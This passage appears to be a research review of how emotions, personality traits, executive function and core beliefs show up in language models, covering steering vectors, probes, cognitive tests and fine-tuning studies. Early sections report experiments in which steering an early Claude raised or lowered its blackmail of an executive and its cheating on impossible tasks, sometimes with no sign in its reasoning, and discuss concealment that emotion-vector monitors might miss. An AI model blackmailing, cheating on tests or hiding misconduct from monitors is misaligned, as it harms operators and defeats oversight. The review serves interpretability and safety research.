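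These experiments distinguish emotions better than the preference experiment does. The added vectors were at most a tenth as long as the activations, and their effects did not depend only on how pleasant the emotion was. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but strong anger led Claude to expose the executive's secret to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

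The researchers also made vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker hides, as when someone passed over for promotion insists that everything is fine. These vectors had small or insignificant effects on blackmail, so being related to emotion is not enough for a vector to change this behaviour.

Steering with the "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating with no sign of emotion in Claude's written reasoning, so an operator who read only the transcript would have missed its influence. This makes it harder to argue that the vector works only by filling the text with desperate language, which Claude then continues.

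The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. They show what effects the vectors can have in that scenario, but are little evidence of how often the same effects occur in ordinary use.

### Random and unrelated vectors

Comparing a vector with random ones of the same length shows how much of its effect is specific to its direction. In a story-writing experiment, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used probes to find directions that should make social events more or less common. A random direction lowered the frequency of these events by 7.8 percentage points at the greatest strength. The probes' directions produced frequencies 33.9 points above and 24.9 points below that of the random direction, so most of their effect was specific.

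The result for emotions is similar. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations with vectors made from images raised its probability of naming the matching emotion and, on average, lowered the probabilities of five other emotions. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this pattern.

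However, a random vector is a weak comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be almost perpendicular to nearly everything the model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a harder comparison, with vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. In a Llama model, the right task's vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, but three vectors with some other structure scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so if it had been the only comparison, the effect would have seemed specific to the right vector.

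An equally demanding test of Claude's "desperate" vector would include comparisons with vectors for urgency, competitiveness and physical pain. If the urgency vector increased cheating as much as the "desperate" vector did, the label "desperate" would be more specific than the evidence supports.

Steering can also work better in one direction than in the other. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), all three raters recognised the intended shift between joy and anger without knowing which way the researchers had steered each text. But while the joyful text was fluent, the angry text was mostly garbled swearing. Outsiders can't easily check Claude for such problems. A blogger who set out to repeat the Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B notes in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* that Anthropic did not release its code and studied only Claude Sonnet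 4.5, whose weights are not public.

### Neurons for the Big Five traits

Personality traits are much easier to detect in a model's activations than to use for controlling its behaviour. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) studied the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They asked instruction-tuned models to name the trait measured by each of the 60 statements in a standard personality questionnaire. Probes could identify the trait from early layers onwards.

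In Llama 3 8B, they then ranked the neurons (units inside the MLP modules) by how well each one's activity picked out the statements for one trait. For example, to make the model mistake a statement about conscientiousness for one about extraversion, they set the top 30 per cent of extraversion neurons to very high values and the top 30 per cent of conscientiousness neurons to very low ones.

After this change at layer 16, the probe's output matched the intended trait more than 80 per cent of the time for some traits. The model's own answers changed less. When Harada and Hamada changed only layer 16, the model almost never gave the intended label. Even when they changed neurons throughout the network, it did so at most about half of the time. Extraversion worked best, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead.

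The probe result is not very surprising, because MLP neurons add directly to the residual stream that the probe reads, and the researchers chose the neurons and trained the probe with the same 60 statements. They report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which matters because the intervention changes so many neurons. The most useful finding is that an intervention at one layer can greatly shift a probe's reading but hardly ever produce the intended answer. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a related result from Frising and Balcells (2026), whose Big Five directions worked well as probes but less well for steering.

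The overlap between neurons for different traits did not match how those traits correlate in people either. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious, but the neurons for those two traits overlapped relatively little, while the neurons for extraversion overlapped more with those for several other traits. This is weak evidence against a human-like structure, because the selection method favoured neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others.

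The model's task was to classify statements. A psychology student can recognize that "I am sometimes shy" measures extraversion without being shy or outgoing themselves. Making the student give the wrong answer would change how they understood the statement without changing their personality.

### From a concept to a state

Claude's emotion vectors affect its choices and conduct, but Sofroniew and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that strengthening the "desperate" vector makes Claude desperate.

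The researchers' method for producing emotion vectors would work for almost any concept. They say it could also produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which Claude can hardly have. So the existence of a "desperate" vector is no evidence that Claude is ever desperate. The researchers instead find Claude's use of the emotion vectors notable. But a hunger vector might also affect behaviour, perhaps by making Claude choose recipes over spreadsheets, and few people would conclude that Claude was hungry.

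The researchers found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other speaker. Neither set is specific to Claude, since both stayed much the same whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers did not find a separate representation of the assistant's own emotions, but they can't rule one out.

They also looked for emotion-related activity that lasts. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a preamble described a speaker's emotion, and the speaker then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of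 the training dialogues. The original vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Earlier context affects later activations to some extent. If a user says that their marriage has been hard lately and then describes an anniversary party, the "happy" vector is less active during the description than if the user had said the marriage was going well. This could be a mood, or just retained information about what the user said.

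Training Claude as an assistant also raised activity for "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" just before its replies, and lowered activity for "playful" and "spiteful", relative to the base model. The shift may reflect a more sober style of answering rather than low mood, since it was similar for neutral and upsetting questions, and on some prompts it went with blunter replies to flattery or more open concern for the user.

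### The assistant as a character

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that its representations of emotion concepts help to produce. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

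The researchers answer the objection that this is only role play by arguing that the assistant is itself a character the model plays. Claude does everything for users in that role, so the emotions it represents the character as having can have real consequences. They also question whether an emotion must be continuously active, since a language model can use attention to look up an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant, instead of keeping the state going as a brain must.

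The answer about role play is convincing about behaviour, because an AI agent that blackmails someone is a problem for its operator even if it was playing a character. The answer is less convincing as a reason to use the word "emotion", because an actor can use what they know about grief to weep without having lost anyone.

The point about attention is also fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers added the vector throughout the task, so the results can't show whether the pattern would continue by itself. A better test would be to add the vector briefly before Claude writes anything, then check for effects many sentences later. For task vectors, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports no evidence that a brief early addition quickly produced a self-sustaining state, though emotions might behave differently.

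### Whether the vectors do what emotions do

In their June 2026 critique, Goldenberg and Gross assess Claude by two things that emotions do in people: interpret situations and reorganise how a person responds.

They find partial support for interpretation, since Claude's vectors depend on what a situation means. But they object to the assumption that each emotion has one consistent vector. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies found no specific, consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. Later work found that patterns vary even between instances of the same emotion. So a stable "afraid" vector looks to them like the learned meaning of a word rather than an emotional process.

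Their conclusion may be right, but the vectors are weak evidence for it. Averaging over 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ, so the method would hide any variability. A researcher could look for variability by comparing the activations for individual frightening passages and measuring how much of each lies along the average. Differences between people's brains are also a poor guide to a single network, though differences between instances of fear in the same person are more relevant.

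Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors change the model's output but do little to reorganise its attention, speed or motivation. As the first section argued, adding a vector could well change what the attention modules draw on, and researchers can measure whether it does. The claim that the vectors do not shift motivation is hard to reconcile with a fall of 303 Elo points, although a series of A-or-B answers is very different from the sustained drive to act that Goldenberg and Gross describe.

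A language model does the same amount of computation for each token, but it can act sooner or later by writing less or more reasoning first. According to the Anthropic analysis that Peiris discusses, negative emotion vectors made a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, more likely to stop and think, and positive ones increased destructive actions. This is some evidence that emotion vectors can change how a model deliberates. The effect differs from that of fear in people, though, since Goldenberg and Gross say that fear speeds up decisions about threats.

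In September 2026, Zare took a position between the two sides, granting that language models have some functional organisation of emotion but denying that they have an emotional character in Aristotle's sense, meaning settled dispositions. On this view, the best current evidence is for emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. That seems a fair reading of the Anthropic results, which show strong effects on behaviour but no sign of anything lasting.

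### Emotions or situations

Peiris suggests that the vectors may represent Claude's situation rather than emotions. On this view, Claude mainly represents features such as how few options remain and whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperation would also represent "an agent running out of options". Strengthening the vector would then increase cheating because agents in stories tend to take extreme measures when they run out of options.

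Peiris points out that a vector for paranoia and one for perfectionism both made Claude Mythos Preview more careful. Paranoia is classed as an emotional state in that analysis and perfectionism as a personality trait, but both fit a situation that calls for caution, which is a good reason to doubt the emotional label. Peiris also notes that the model's "satisfied" vector rose when it gave up on proving an unprovable statement and confidently presented a wrong proof, and considers this odd for an emotion because nothing had been achieved. This argument is weaker, since people are often satisfied with wrong answers.

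The two readings are also hard to separate in principle, because many psychologists think that emotions arise from how a person appraises a situation. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had reported only autoencoder features for these episodes. If the concealment features were active and the emotion vectors were not, a monitor that relied on the emotion vectors would miss this kind of misconduct. But that would not show that the vectors fail to represent emotions, since a person can hide something calmly.

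A more direct test would keep the situation the same and change only the emotion. While Claude worked on an impossible programming task, a researcher could weaken the "desperate" vector and ask Claude whether any honest solution would pass. If Claude cheated less but still answered that none would, the vector would have to represent something more than the lack of options. If Claude instead said that an honest solution existed, weakening the vector would have changed its assessment of the task, as Peiris's account predicts.

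## Evidence from cognitive tests and circuits for executive function

The Anthropic researchers made a vector for desperation from stories that express it, but stories don't express processes such as inhibition. Researchers looking for executive function in AI models have therefore started with psychologists' tests, and a few have then looked for the parts of a network that produce the scores.

### Memory and card sorting as prompts

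de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, a study that first appeared in 2025, gave text versions of seven classic tests to six open instruct models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. In the digit-span tests, the model repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. In the n-back test, it sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier. For card sorting, the prompt describes a card in words, the model picks a pile, and the next message tells it whether it was right. Small changes of wording can alter a model's score, so the researchers wrote 30 versions of the prompts.

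All six models repeated 50 digits forwards almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. But a transformer can look back at the digits instead of having to remember them as people do, so for the models the task is closer to copying from a page. Reversing the list was much harder. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0 for Qwen2 7B to 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. On the 3-back test, the models scored between 67 and 85 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for people.

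On the card-sorting test, with instructions like those people get, the six models and two vision-language models (which also accept images) sorted 12 to 41 per cent of cards correctly, compared with 77 per cent for healthy adults. Six of the eight scored between 30 and 34 per cent. Choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33 per cent, so most of them had apparently learned very little from the feedback. Spelling out a strategy raised the best score to 52 per cent.

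de Langis and colleagues note that a person with such scores might be cognitively impaired. The errors were of a different kind, though. Patients known for failing this test keep sorting by the old rule, but these models made slightly fewer perseverative errors than healthy adults, because they seldom learned a rule well enough to get stuck on it. Their scores therefore say little about shifting.

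Other models did far better when they could reason in writing. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three commercial models, ten times in each condition, and 30 people. Each test had 64 cards to sort, and the sorting rule changed after ten correct cards in a row. The table gives the average number of ten-card runs completed, as published in May 2025. People averaged 4.7.

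| Model | Images, answer only | Text, answer only | Images, step-by-step reasoning | Text, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The models' training data may have included descriptions of this famous test, so Hao and colleagues also made a version about sorting alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, which rules out memory for particular cards. However, a model trained on descriptions of how to solve the original test could use the same strategy on the new version.

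Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 0.5 runs under one procedure and 5.0 under another, so its flexibility is hard to judge. A model that reasons in writing can note the current rule and refer to it when sorting the next card, as a person could with a notepad. However, reasoning does not always lead to good performance. In tests by de Langis and colleagues, a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B never sorted more than 30 per cent of cards correctly.

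### Newer models and harder pictures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reports results for ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. The card-sorting score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses needed to get five in a row right, so a perfect run scored 1. People averaged 0.78, or 0.84 if they could see a record of their earlier moves. When the test was given as text, the best models matched or beat people.

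The battery also included a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which players lose points for reopening a box they should know is empty. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, which the models always had. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the record removes the need to hold information in mind, but that the task still tests the ability to update and use it.

GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a picture version of the search and 0.99 when the same information was also given in text. Haznitrama and colleagues take such jumps as a sign that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had trouble reading the picture, so the lower score would reflect vision more than working memory. Scores can also vary widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of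 0.38 across three runs.

Vision may also explain part of a widely reported Stroop result. *AI fails classic attention test*, a June 2026 news release from the journal *PNAS Nexus*, describes a study by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan, who showed models lists of colour words in mismatched ink. GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the ink colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 per cent in lists of 10 and 15 per cent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate up to 20 words but fell to 24 per cent at 40. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. The release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which according to TechRadar came from follow-up tests in September 2025.

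Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention is fundamentally limited in resolving conflict. According to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models read words almost perfectly and stayed accurate on long lists of colour words printed in matching ink. But a model can answer a matching item just by reading the word, so good scores there don't show that it can find the ink colour of the thirtieth word in a picture. A list of 40 coloured rows of asterisks would test that directly, and if a model failed on those too, its problem would not be inhibition.

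If models have a general weakness in inhibition, they should also struggle when a prompt forbids something. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions to follow while they worked on another task. Compliance dropped by 2 to 21 per cent with the added task. Instructions about how to end the answer were affected most, while instructions to avoid something were almost unaffected. This does not fit well with a general weakness in inhibition, although avoiding a comma may be much easier than ignoring a word in the middle of a picture.

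The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. Scores changed so much between model generations that none of the failures establishes a limit on current models.

### A speeded test without reaction times

Miyake and colleagues measured inhibition by how much mismatched words slowed students down. A language model has no reaction time, so de Langis and colleagues used accuracy and the probability of the right answer instead, which measure something slightly different. People get 93 to 96 per cent of conflicting flanker items right, so their slower responses mostly reflect the extra time that successful control takes. When a model makes errors, something has failed, but it may not be control.

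In the letter version of the flanker task, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94 per cent of matching strings correctly but only 47 per cent of conflicting ones. There are two possible answers, so guessing would produce about the same score on conflicting strings, while a model that always answered according to the surrounding letters would score zero. Llama may have answered according to the surrounding letters about half the time, or it may often have failed to identify the middle letter. One reasoning model's output in the study included a question about whether the "middle" letter was the third in the sequence. Results on matching strings can't distinguish between these explanations, because every letter in them leads to the same answer. Strings whose surrounding letters have no assigned answer would be a better control.

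The length of a reasoning model's reasoning is its closest equivalent to a reaction time. The reasoning version of Llama scored 91 per cent on conflicting strings, but de Langis and colleagues found that reasoning was equally long for matching and conflicting items, so the models showed no conflict effect by this measure.

Whether the human test means the same thing for a model also depends on what it measures in people. Some researchers argue that the common factor behind executive tasks is only processing speed, which has no obvious counterpart in a single pass through a network. If the factor is instead the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it, a network could have that ability, and researchers could look for it in the activations.

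### Units that respond to conflict

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that when three models were told not to think about a concept, probes still detected it, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92. In Mistral 7B, the concept stood out most at layer 0, apparently before any layer had processed the words. The effect there must come from the prompt's vocabulary, so it provides little evidence about suppression.

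*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested for a more specific sign of control. People usually handle a conflicting Stroop item better if the previous item also conflicted. Hu showed 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours. Twelve gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word didn't match its ink than when it did. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, already answered every item correctly.

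A mismatched first word may help only by clarifying the instructions, without any increase in cognitive control. Hu partly acknowledges this less interesting explanation. If the first word is BLUE in red ink and the model answers "red", that answer makes it clear that the task is to name the ink color. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits reading the word just as well.

Hu then examined one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, with transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders. A group of units in layers 24 and 25 was more active when one conflict followed another. Removing the group raised Stroop errors on mismatched second words from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent after a matching first word, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent after a mismatched one. Performance on matching second words hardly changed.

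These units clearly matter for the task, but the result does not show that they inhibit reading. A network that had lost the ink colour, or the instruction to name it, would also read the word instead, so it would fail on mismatched words and succeed on matching ones, which is the pattern Hu found. The units also do not seem to be the source of the adaptation, because without them the model still made far fewer errors after a mismatched first word.

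The units were also active across many unrelated texts and had no clear interpretation. Hu suggests that they serve a general function. If so, removing them should impair performance on other conflict tasks, such as the flanker task, but not the naming of coloured asterisks. But removing such widely active units could also impair many other abilities. Without them, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming a colour, which looks more like general disruption than a loss of inhibition.

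### When "doctor" means "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, avoids pictures altogether. A prompt says that "doctor" means "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". Wang measured how strongly a model preferred the right answer:

$$S = \log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital})$$

A neutral version of the prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". The drop in $S$ from the neutral prompt to the conflicting one measures interference. For the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, $S$ averaged 16.64 with neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", an interference of 8.61. The model still strongly preferred "forest", so an accuracy test would not have detected the interference. In that respect, the measure is more like human reaction time than error rates are.

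All 11 models showed interference on average. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, interference was larger when the model had a stronger habitual preference for the wrong answer, as one would expect if habit causes the conflict. The exception was redefinition with antonyms, such as "small" redefined as "big". Wang considers this kind the closest to the Stroop task.

Wang used antonyms for activation patching in five small models, copying activations from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one. A recovery ratio $R$ of 1 means that the patch fully restored the neutral preference. Patching three positions together (the redefined word, its new meaning and the later mention of the word in the question) gave average values of $R$ from 0.92 to 1.06, while patching the best pair of positions gave 0.59 to 0.89. When the activations at all three positions came from a different item, average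 recovery was between −0.58 and −4.16, meaning that the patch moved the models' preference further from the neutral one.

Near-complete recovery does not establish that the model has a control mechanism, because the neutral prompt contains no conflict to control. Two of the three patched positions are where the prompts differ, so the patch largely removes the conflict instead of showing how the model resolves it. The failure with another item's activations is also unsurprising, since they usually carry a different right answer. Wang proposes testing activations from an item with the same answer.

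The changes in the two answers' scores are more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, the successful patch lowered the habitual answer's score by 3.72 and left the right answer's score almost unchanged. Wang then repeated the patch but took the activation for the new meaning from another item. This lowered the habitual answer's score by 6.02 and the right answer's by 8.04. A researcher who looked only at the habitual answer would have concluded that the failed patch produced stronger inhibition, but successful control also requires the model to preserve the right answer.

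### Testing for a double dissociation

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Cognitive Mirrors*, using GPT-4o to break reasoning problems into 3,402 small questions. Each question was labelled with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, arithmetic or decision-making, and people checked the labels. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the function from the outputs of a model's attention heads, the units that make up each attention module. They then reduced the output of the heads that contributed most to each label almost to zero.

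Silencing the heads for retrieval usually harmed retrieval more than silencing random heads did, but this alone is weak evidence of specialisation. Those heads might matter for everything, or retrieval might be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation to rule out these explanations. If one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X, the losses can't be explained by one ability being more fragile.

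Ma and colleagues ran this test on retrieval (finding information in the text) and recall (using stored knowledge). The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed much the same after they silenced each set of heads. They call this percentage "accuracy", though it does not measure whether the answers were right.

| Heads silenced | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3 8B, retrieval | Qwen3 8B, recall |
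|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen3 8B shows a double dissociation. Silencing its retrieval heads damaged retrieval and left recall intact, while silencing its recall heads did the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than silencing the recall heads did. A second measure of answer similarity does separate the two functions, so the conclusion depends on the measure. The sets of heads also differ in size. In Llama, the arithmetic set has 59 heads and the inference set has 139, and a fair comparison would silence equal numbers.

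The eight functions don't include inhibition, updating or shifting, so the study can't show whether these three have separate or shared components. Testing this would require several tasks for each function, because of task impurity, and a version of each task without the executive demand. The invented figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy a model might lose.

| Component removed | Stroop conflict | Arrow conflict | Naming coloured asterisks | Updating a list | Switching rules |
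|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 38 |

Here A would be a good candidate for inhibition and B for shifting. If removing A also lowered scores on updating and switching by 30 points, A would look more like the common factor in the nested model of human scores. If removing A lowered the score on arrows by only 2 points, A would probably be part of how the model handles colour words. The ideal result would show that this network relies on different parts for different kinds of control, but not that those parts correspond to the human factors.

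### Why a process may have no direction

The search for components at least allows for a process with many parts. A search for a single "inhibition direction" could fail even in a network that inhibits well, because inhibition may lower a different score for each word. Suppose a network keeps a score for each of three colour answers. The word BLUE adds 3 to the score for blue, and red ink adds 1 to the score for red. To name the ink, the network cuts the word's contribution from 3 to 0.6, which lowers the score for blue by 2.4 and lets red win. When the word is GREEN or RED, the same cut lowers the score for green or red instead.

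With the answers in the order red, blue, green, and each word equally common, the average of these changes is

$$\frac{(-2.4, 0, 0) + (0, -2.4, 0) + (0, 0, -2.4)}{3} = (-0.8, -0.8, -0.8).$$

Subtracting the average activations of runs without inhibition from those of runs with inhibition gives this direction. Adding it to a run without inhibition lowers the scores of all three answers equally, so the network still outputs "blue". The network inhibits on every trial, but what it subtracts depends on the word.

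In real models, a component's function can also change with the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same attention heads can support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another. A researcher who studied only the second task might have named them inhibition heads.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured such changes. Their prompts stated which links existed between points A, B and C. One task asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A linked directly to C. In the small model Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. If control consists partly of changes in how components affect each other, a probe that reads activations at a single location in the model could miss it.

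Mohapatra and Bassett found a direction in Gemma 2 9B's activations that indicates which task the model is doing. They calculated it as the difference between the model's average activations for questions about two different facts. When they added it early in the network, the model answered about the other fact even though the written instruction stayed the same, and the same later heads began to respond to different facts. The same intervention also worked in Qwen3 14B. To check whether the connections between heads had changed too, they predicted a later head's response from an earlier one's. Using the relationship measured for the current task, instead of an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

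This direction represents a goal, and defenders of the nested model think the common factor maintains goals. It does not represent the ability to shift, because the researchers did the switching. To study shifting, a researcher could find a similar direction for each card-sorting rule and track them all during a test. A model that perseverates should keep the old rule's direction active after being told that the rule is wrong. A model that finds the new rule and then loses it, as weaker models did in the March 2026 battery, should switch to the new rule's direction on time and then drift away from it.

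## Evidence from training models on a single core belief

The thoughts of someone who feels incapable are easy to write, unlike sentences that express inhibition. Wu and colleagues used this in October 2026 to test Beck's theory on language models. They trained models on first reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from the same core belief. Then they checked whether the models' ways of coping, remembering and explaining events had also shifted towards that belief. Because they had tried to install the construct themselves, they knew in advance what they should find.

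### Six versions of each model

The beliefs form three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The researchers took 173 situations from a psychiatrist's clinical cases and paired them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each pairing, GPT-4o wrote one reply reflecting each belief and one neutral reply, which produced about 343 replies per belief. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies.

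The researchers used ten instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each belief they trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a model's weights. If $W$ is one of the original weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

leaving out a scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The six versions of a model therefore differ only in their adapters. A prompt told each version that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

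Wu and colleagues set out three accounts of what such training might do:

- **Association.** The model links certain wording to certain events. Its answers to other kinds of question may change, but in no consistent direction.
- **Register.** The model becomes generally more negative or positive. Training on "incapable" then makes it favour worthless and unlovable replies just as much.
- **Construct.** The model acquires the belief. Its answers to other kinds of question shift towards that belief more than towards the other two of the same valence (negative or positive).

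Another possibility is that the model learns to play a stock character, such as an insecure colleague, whose habits it has already picked up from its training text. This would produce much the same pattern as the third account.

### The Schema Coherence Inventory

To measure the change, clinicians wrote the Schema Coherence Inventory, which has 96 everyday situations, 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's theory. The levels are core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, automatic thoughts, emotion, coping, attention and memory, attribution (how a person explains why something happened) and appraisal (how a person treats evidence against the belief). Each situation comes with a question and six replies, one for each belief.

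Nine clinically trained raters, who had not seen the key, matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. When they made errors, they nearly always confused two domains, such as worth and connection. They confused opposite ends of the same domain in under 1 per cent of judgements.

The researchers also gave a 48-item Chinese version to 515 adults. The number of negative replies a person chose had a reliability of 0.91 and correlated 0.51 with depressive symptoms and −0.56 with self-esteem. People above the usual cut-off for depression chose negative replies on 36.4 per cent of items, while everyone else did so on 18.8 per cent.

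These results support the inventory as a measure of how negatively people see themselves, but not as a measure of three separate negative beliefs. Often choosing "incapable" replies at one level predicted "incapable" replies at other levels barely better than it predicted "worthless" ones. On average, correlations within the same belief exceeded those between different beliefs by 0.01 for negative beliefs and 0.13 for positive ones. Wu and colleagues point out that few of these adults were depressed and that a model, unlike a person, can be given one belief at a time. But the human data provide almost no evidence for the distinctions that the experiment on models relies on.

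### From six scores to a shift

A model does not write an answer to the inventory. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each reply and count the most probable one as its choice. Longer replies would lose unfairly, so they average over the tokens:

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p(r_t \mid \text{context and earlier tokens})$$

For example, a six-token reply with a total log-probability of −11.4 scores −1.9. In an invented attribution item, the situation is "Your team wins a contract you worked on", and the question is "Why did that happen?"

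| Reply | Belief | Score before training | Score after "incapable" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It worked out because I hardly mattered." | Worthless | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| "The client liked everyone else." | Unlovable | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| "The others fixed my mistakes." | Incapable | −2.5 | **−1.9** |
| "I had earned my place there." | Worthy | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| "People enjoy working with me." | Lovable | −2.4 | −2.7 |
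| "I planned the bid well." | Capable | **−2.2** | −2.6 |

The model chose "capable" before training and "incapable" afterwards. Suppose that, over 60 items, it chose the incapable reply 10 times before training and 24 times afterwards. The share of incapable replies would then have risen from 16.7 to 40.0 per cent, a shift of 23.3 percentage points.

Before training, models choose some beliefs more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose "incapable" on 28 per cent of items and "lovable" on 7 per cent. The six shares must average 16.7 per cent because the model chooses one of six replies each time. Wu and colleagues measured each shift from the model's own starting share for that belief and averaged the shifts over the six beliefs.

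### Shifts of 14 to 24 points

The main analysis used 60 items from five levels. It left out automatic thoughts, which the models had trained on, and emotion and appraisal, which overlapped with some training questions. At the five levels, the share of the trained belief rose by 14.4 points in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, and by 23.9 points in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The 95 per cent interval for the rise excluded zero in every model. The researchers trained four of the models from three random seeds each, and the results were similar across seeds.

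| Level | Average shift over ten models (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Core beliefs | 25.3 | 19.4 to 31.9 |
| Intermediate beliefs | 25.0 | 19.4 to 30.6 |
| Automatic thoughts (trained) | 22.4 | 15.3 to 27.8 |
| Coping | 13.6 | 8.3 to 22.2 |
| Attention and memory | 16.0 | 8.3 to 20.8 |
| Attribution | 19.0 | 9.7 to 23.6 |

The association account does not predict this. The models had learned reactions to events and then chose matching memories and explanations, though very few of the training replies contained either.

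The shift was also more than a change in valence. After training, Llama 3.1 8B chose replies of the trained valence on 76.9 per cent of items. If it had learned only valence, it would have split those choices equally among three beliefs, choosing each on 25.6 per cent of items, a shift of about 9 percentage points. The actual shift was about 23 points, so general negativity or positivity accounts for perhaps two-fifths of the effect in this model, and something more specific accounts for the rest.

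### Controls for simpler explanations

Training on neutral replies did not reproduce the shift, but it did make three models choose "worthy" 13.9 to 24.4 points more often. The average change over all six beliefs can't reveal such effects, because a gain for one reply is always offset by losses for others. The better evidence is that each model chose the trained belief more often with the belief adapter than with the matching neutral adapter, in all 18 combinations of belief and seed.

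Overlap in wording explains only part of the shift. No inventory reply appeared word for word in the training text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 39 points for the third of items whose correct replies most resembled the training text and 15 points for the third whose replies resembled it least. Removing the most similar items changed the results of six models by at most 2.2 points.

To separate valence from belief, Wu and colleagues also fitted a regression to the change in each reply's relative probability, on a logarithmic scale:

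$$\Delta = 0.18\,(\text{valence}) + 0.36\,(\text{trained belief}) + 0.17\,(\text{opposite belief})$$

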